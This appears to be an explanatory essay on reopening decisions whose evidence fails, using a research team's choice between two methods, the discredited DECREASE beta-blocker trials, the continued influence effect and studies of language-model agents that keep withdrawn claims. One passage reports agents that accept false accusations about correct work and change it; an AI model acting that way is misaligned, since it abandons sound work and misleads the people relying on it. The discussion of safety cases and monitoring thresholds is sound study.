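The team can retrain model M because it still has the base model and the training examples, but it can't redo decision Q in the same way. When table T showed method A six points ahead, the team dropped method B, spent three months' budget on A, and moved B's engineers to other projects. The corrected gap is two points, but the money is spent and the engineers are busy on those projects.

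A program can regenerate a stale table such as T, but it can't produce the three months of work on B that nobody did, because each experiment would have depended on the one before. Abouzahra (2026) builds this distinction into the rules of *NAQD Env*, a benchmark that tests whether language models suspend the right actions when the grounds for them change. Under these rules, withdrawing an action stops any part of it that is still pending but does not undo the effects of a completed action.

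### Four kinds of decision

| Kind of decision | Example from Q | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | It reserved next month's computing time for A | Give some of the time to B |
| Compensable | It moved B's engineers to other projects | Pay for new people to learn B's code |
| Can only be acknowledged | It spent three months' budget on A | Record the mistake and tell the funder |
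| Path never taken | It didn't run B's next experiments | Start them now, three months late |

One decision can include all four, and the mix changes with time. On the day after Q, the team could have reversed nearly everything. Each week after that, some choices stopped being reversible, and the team could only compensate for them, as a correction does for message N, or acknowledge them.

A dependency graph lists only work that exists, so a forward query from S finds Q but not the experiments that Q prevented, which makes them easy to overlook. Their absence also distorts later comparisons. If the team tests A against B again today, A will have had three more months of improvement, and its larger lead would be partly due to the original bug. A fair test would compare the two methods as they stood when the team made Q, or give B a similar amount of work first.

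### The DECREASE trials

Xu and colleagues traced distorted reviews to 157 guideline documents, and one older case shows in detail what happens to a guideline when its evidence fails. The DECREASE studies were six Dutch studies on heart risks in surgery, led by Don Poldermans of Erasmus University. Two were randomized trials of starting beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, shortly before an operation, and both reported far fewer deaths with the treatment. According to *Quantity Over Quality*, US bodies put the treatment on lists of safe practices and used it to measure hospital quality.

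In a 2009 guideline, the European Society of Cardiology gave perioperative beta blockade its strongest recommendation, class I, for patients with certain heart problems who were having high-risk surgery. *Perioperative β blockade* (Cole and Francis, 2014) gives the critics' account. Poldermans chaired the task force that wrote the guideline, and the guideline's first three authors had worked on all six DECREASE studies.

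In November 2011 Erasmus University reported that the studies were unreliable and contained fictitious data, and dismissed Poldermans for research misconduct. In the one study with full patient data, at least 97% of the patients could not have taken part as described. Investigators found no document showing that any patient in DECREASE IV, one of the two randomized trials, had been prescribed the drug. The investigation did not cover the other trial, DECREASE I, which was more than ten years old.

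Cole, Francis and three colleagues published a meta-analysis without the DECREASE trials in July 2013. In the nine trials they still trusted, 162 of 5,264 patients who started beta-blockers died, compared with 129 of 5,265 who took a placebo. The pooled risk of death was 27% higher with the drugs (95% confidence interval 1% to 60%). Non-fatal heart attacks fell by 27% and strokes rose by 73%. In the terms used for claim C2, the university's report undercut the recommendation and the remaining trials rebutted it, although one large trial, POISE, dominated the pooled result.

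| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2011 | Erasmus University discredits the trials; a week later the ESC expresses confidence in its guideline |
| March 2013 | The ESC's board schedules a new guideline for summer 2014 |
| July 2013 | The meta-analysis appears |
| August 2014 | The ESC lowers the recommendation from class I to class IIb ("less well established") |

The recommendation kept its class for more than two and a half years after the trials lost their credibility, and for a year after the meta-analysis. The ESC reviewed its guidelines every four years and did not bring the revision forward in response to the new evidence. In the meantime, it issued an interim statement with two American societies, advising doctors to decide case by case. This warning also appears at the front of a copy of the ESC's 2009 guideline.

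Even the new guideline did not fully remove the discredited data. It stated that the DECREASE trials had been excluded, but Cole and Francis found DECREASE I in meta-analyses that it cited. One passage mentioned a benefit in six studies that adjusted the dose to a patient's heart rate. Four of those studies had no relevant events, and the other two were DECREASE I and DECREASE IV. Because the guideline depended on these two trials indirectly, a search of its own reference list would not have found them.

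In *Beta Blockers and Perioperative Care* (2014), the ESC argued that POISE had used very high doses immediately before surgery, which the ESC guideline didn't recommend, and that a low dose started several days earlier might still help. Cole and Francis replied that the POISE dose was roughly equivalent to a conventional one. The American review *Perioperative beta blockade in noncardiac surgery* (2014) also found more deaths when patients started the drugs within a day of surgery, but without DECREASE, it had too little data on starting two or more days before. If the apparent success of DECREASE discouraged other researchers from testing an early start, removing the bad data could not supply the missing trials.

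### How many people died?

In January 2014 Cole and Francis published an article in the *European Heart Journal* with an estimate of the deaths that the recommendation might have caused. The journal removed it within 48 hours, explaining that it should have gone through peer review. In a comment below Retraction Watch's *Quickest withdrawal ever?* (2014), they set out the calculation:

```
operations per year in Europe            40 million
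× share of patients who die              1.9%
× share of those deaths due to drugs     0.27 / 1.27 = 21%
= deaths per year                        about 160,000
= deaths in five years                   about 800,000
```

Another commenter objected that the trials covered patients at raised risk, while the calculation included every operation in Europe. If a fifth of operations were major and half of those patients were at high risk, the total would fall to 80,000. The confidence interval adds more uncertainty. The same formula gives about 38,000 deaths in five years at the interval's lower end, a 1% increase in risk, and 1.4 million at its upper end, a 60% increase. The formula also assumes that every patient started the drugs, and some doctors would have prescribed them without the guideline.

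Cole and Francis had described their figure as one possible estimate. Francis had already told Journal Watch (2013) that nobody could reliably assess the extent of the damage. The ESC could change its advice for future patients, but it could not repeat past operations without the drugs. It could only acknowledge that some patients may have died because of the advice.

### Why withdrawn claims keep their influence

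People who review an old decision may still reason from the result that misled them. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) notes that it occurs even in people who explicitly accept the correction.

The standard experiment, which Johnson and Seifert used in 1994, asks people to read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentions oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. A later one corrects this, saying the closet was empty. Participants then answer questions such as why there was so much smoke. Researchers count the answers that refer to the paint or gas and compare the count with that of a group that never read about either. Many participants remember the correction but still use the paint to explain the smoke.

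Estimates of how much a false claim still influences people after it is corrected vary widely. Walter and Tukachinsky's 2020 meta-analysis pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a small average effect, a correlation of −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. An earlier meta-analysis by Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017) used a different selection of studies and estimated the remaining effect at 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. Both found that corrections reduce the false claim's influence but don't fully remove it.

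An alternative explanation reduces the effect. In the warehouse experiment, people referred to the paint less often if the correction also mentioned evidence of arson. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, or when the correction came late. Chan and colleagues found that false beliefs persisted more strongly in people who had thought of their own reasons for them. All four conditions are likely in a research team that trusted its own script, discussed T for weeks and wrote a justification for Q. The team should therefore explain why A looked six points ahead ("the script gave credit for blank answers"), not just announce that T is withdrawn.

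A thorough rebuttal can work well. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had a model argue for conspiracy theories. They then told participants that the model had misled them, and rebutted each false claim. Participants ended up believing the theories less than they had before the conversation. However, the study measured stated beliefs, while the warehouse experiment measures what people infer when nobody asks about the claim directly.

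### Withdrawn claims in an agent's context

No study appears to have run the warehouse experiment on language-model agents by leaving both a claim and its explicit withdrawal in the context and measuring the agents' later inferences. Several studies have tested parts of this design.

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) is the closest study. Ding gave models a statement, such as the day of a meeting, followed by a correction, and measured how likely they were to repeat the old day. In the control, the old day appeared in a statement about a different event. For eight of nine open-weight models, the odds of giving the old answer rather than the new one were about 1.8 to 10 times as high as in the control. Even a tenfold increase can leave the old answer unlikely, and the models were completing a sentence, not carrying out a project. Ding concludes that removing the original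 statement works better than adding a correction.

The old statement may also regain influence as a conversation continues. *Lost with a Map* (2026) found that all eight models it tested relied more on the new value than on the old one immediately after an update. Four turns later, four of them relied more on the old value, and the other four showed no clear difference.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models reasoning problems with wrong solutions in the prompt and told them to check those solutions before solving the problem. On ten competition problems, one wrong solution cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%, but GPT-5's only from 89% to 88%. Stronger models may be much less vulnerable, though GPT-5 lost about six points on two of the other problem sets. In further tests, models still did worse when the prompt labelled the solution as wrong.

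Deleting messages from a conversation can make agents much less likely to repeat a false answer. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), agents scheduling a meeting had accepted a false claim that one participant was travelling. When asked again with the complete conversation, they gave the false answer 58% of the time. After the researchers deleted selected messages, the figure fell to 2%. The experiment doesn't compare deletion with correction, because nobody had withdrawn the claim in the complete conversation.

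Deleting data can't remove what a model has already learned in training. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, deleted a gene from a biology dataset and asked an agent which gene identified a type of cell. The agent noted that the gene was missing but still gave it as the answer. Across ten tasks, agents followed reversed evidence in 58% of runs when they could see the genes' names and in 93% when they couldn't.

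As with any independent check, an agent helping to reconsider Q should start in a new conversation, without the old table or the arguments for dropping B. The team could also label the methods X and Y, so that the agent can't connect them with anything in its memory about A.

### Recording a decision so that it can be reopened

A program can find affected decisions only if they are in the dependency graph. The reconstruction of EviGraph that Kumar and colleagues tested missed all the affected decisions because its graph did not include them.

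The record also needs the claims that the decision relied on, the point at which the team would choose differently, and a date or event that prompts a review. The record for Q could look like this:

```
decision Q:     stop work on method B
relied on:      C2 (A leads by at least 5 points)
evidence:       T version 1, V version 1
restart B if:   the gap falls below 3 points
review when:    T or V changes, or on 1 March
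keep:           B's code, trained models and test answers
owner:          project lead
```

The last two lines make reopening practical. Someone has to be responsible for the review, and storing B's files makes B much easier to restart. The restart threshold is lower than the original five points because restarting has costs that carrying on would not have had, such as training new engineers. The budget already spent on A should not affect the threshold, because the team can't recover it either way.

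The gap in the repaired T is two points, which is below three, so Q reopens, but the team doesn't have to reverse it. A is still ahead, and the team might run a two-week comparison before committing more money to B. If the team decides to keep A, it should write a new record with the actual reason, such as the cost of restarting, because C2 can no longer justify the choice. If the gap had been four points, C2 would also have failed, but B would have stayed closed once the project lead had recorded a new reason.

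The triggers need to be explicit because agents often fail to notice that a new fact undermines an old plan. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this with everyday conversations in *STALE*. In one example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, and the model should stop suggesting the bicycle. The best model they tested was right 55.2% of the time. The changes in that test are implicit, but explicit notices may not be enough either. Abouzahra gave three small open-weight models a full list of which actions depended on which premises, then told them that some premises had failed. The models withdrew at most 6% of the actions they should have. Further training on such cases greatly improved the one model Abouzahra retrained, so unfamiliarity with the rules probably explains part of the failure. A program that compares the gap with the number in the record avoids the problem.

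### Safety cases that change with their evidence

AI companies face the same problem when they decide to release a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In other industries, companies typically write one before deployment and seldom revise it. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed a system for keeping safety cases up to date.

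Their design uses two methods from the self-driving car industry. The first stores the argument in a form that a program can check against the current state of the system. The second links claims to measurable indicators with thresholds. Suppose a company releases a model partly because it solves fewer than 10% of a set of hacking tasks. If fixing the scoring script raises the figure to 25%, the indicator crosses its threshold, and the program flags the claim and the arguments that use it. People then decide whether to restrict the model.

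Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the design on a template for a safety case about hacking, which doesn't show how well it would work for a deployed model. They also stress that the original argument still has to be right, particularly for severe risks. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict access the same day, but it can't recall copies of weights it has published.

The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) combines triggers and dates in a similar way. Companies that follow its safety chapter write a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable and what would invalidate that judgement. They update the report when something materially undermines their reasons and, for their most capable models, generally at least every six months.

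### The case against constant reopening

It is hard to commit to a decision that anyone can reopen at any time. Few engineers would move to method B if the next rerun might rule it out again, and a partner can't plan around a choice that changes every week. An agent that reviewed Q after every complaint could also abandon a sound choice. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which agents accept false accusations about work they completed correctly and then change it.

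Telling an agent to stand firm against criticism can make it ignore real defects, according to *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026). In the paper's method, the agent writes down its main claims, evidence and confidence before it reads any criticism. It then checks specific objections against this record and asks for details when an objection is vague. A decision record serves the same purpose for a team if the team sets the thresholds before it knows the new result.

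Separate thresholds for stopping and restarting also prevent a decision from flipping back and forth. Suppose A's true lead is exactly five points and the random error in the measured gap has a standard deviation of one point. With a single threshold of five, about half of all reruns would reopen Q. With a restart threshold of three, only about 2% would. The drawback is that B stays closed if its true deficit is four points, even though the team would not have dropped it for a gap that small.

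Thresholds work only for changes that someone thought to measure. If the test questions leaked into A's training data, the gap might stay at six points but be meaningless, so the record also needs a rule for unexpected evidence. The team could agree to reopen Q for any fault that someone can reproduce, such as a blank answer that S marks as correct, and to log vaguer doubts for the review on 1 March.
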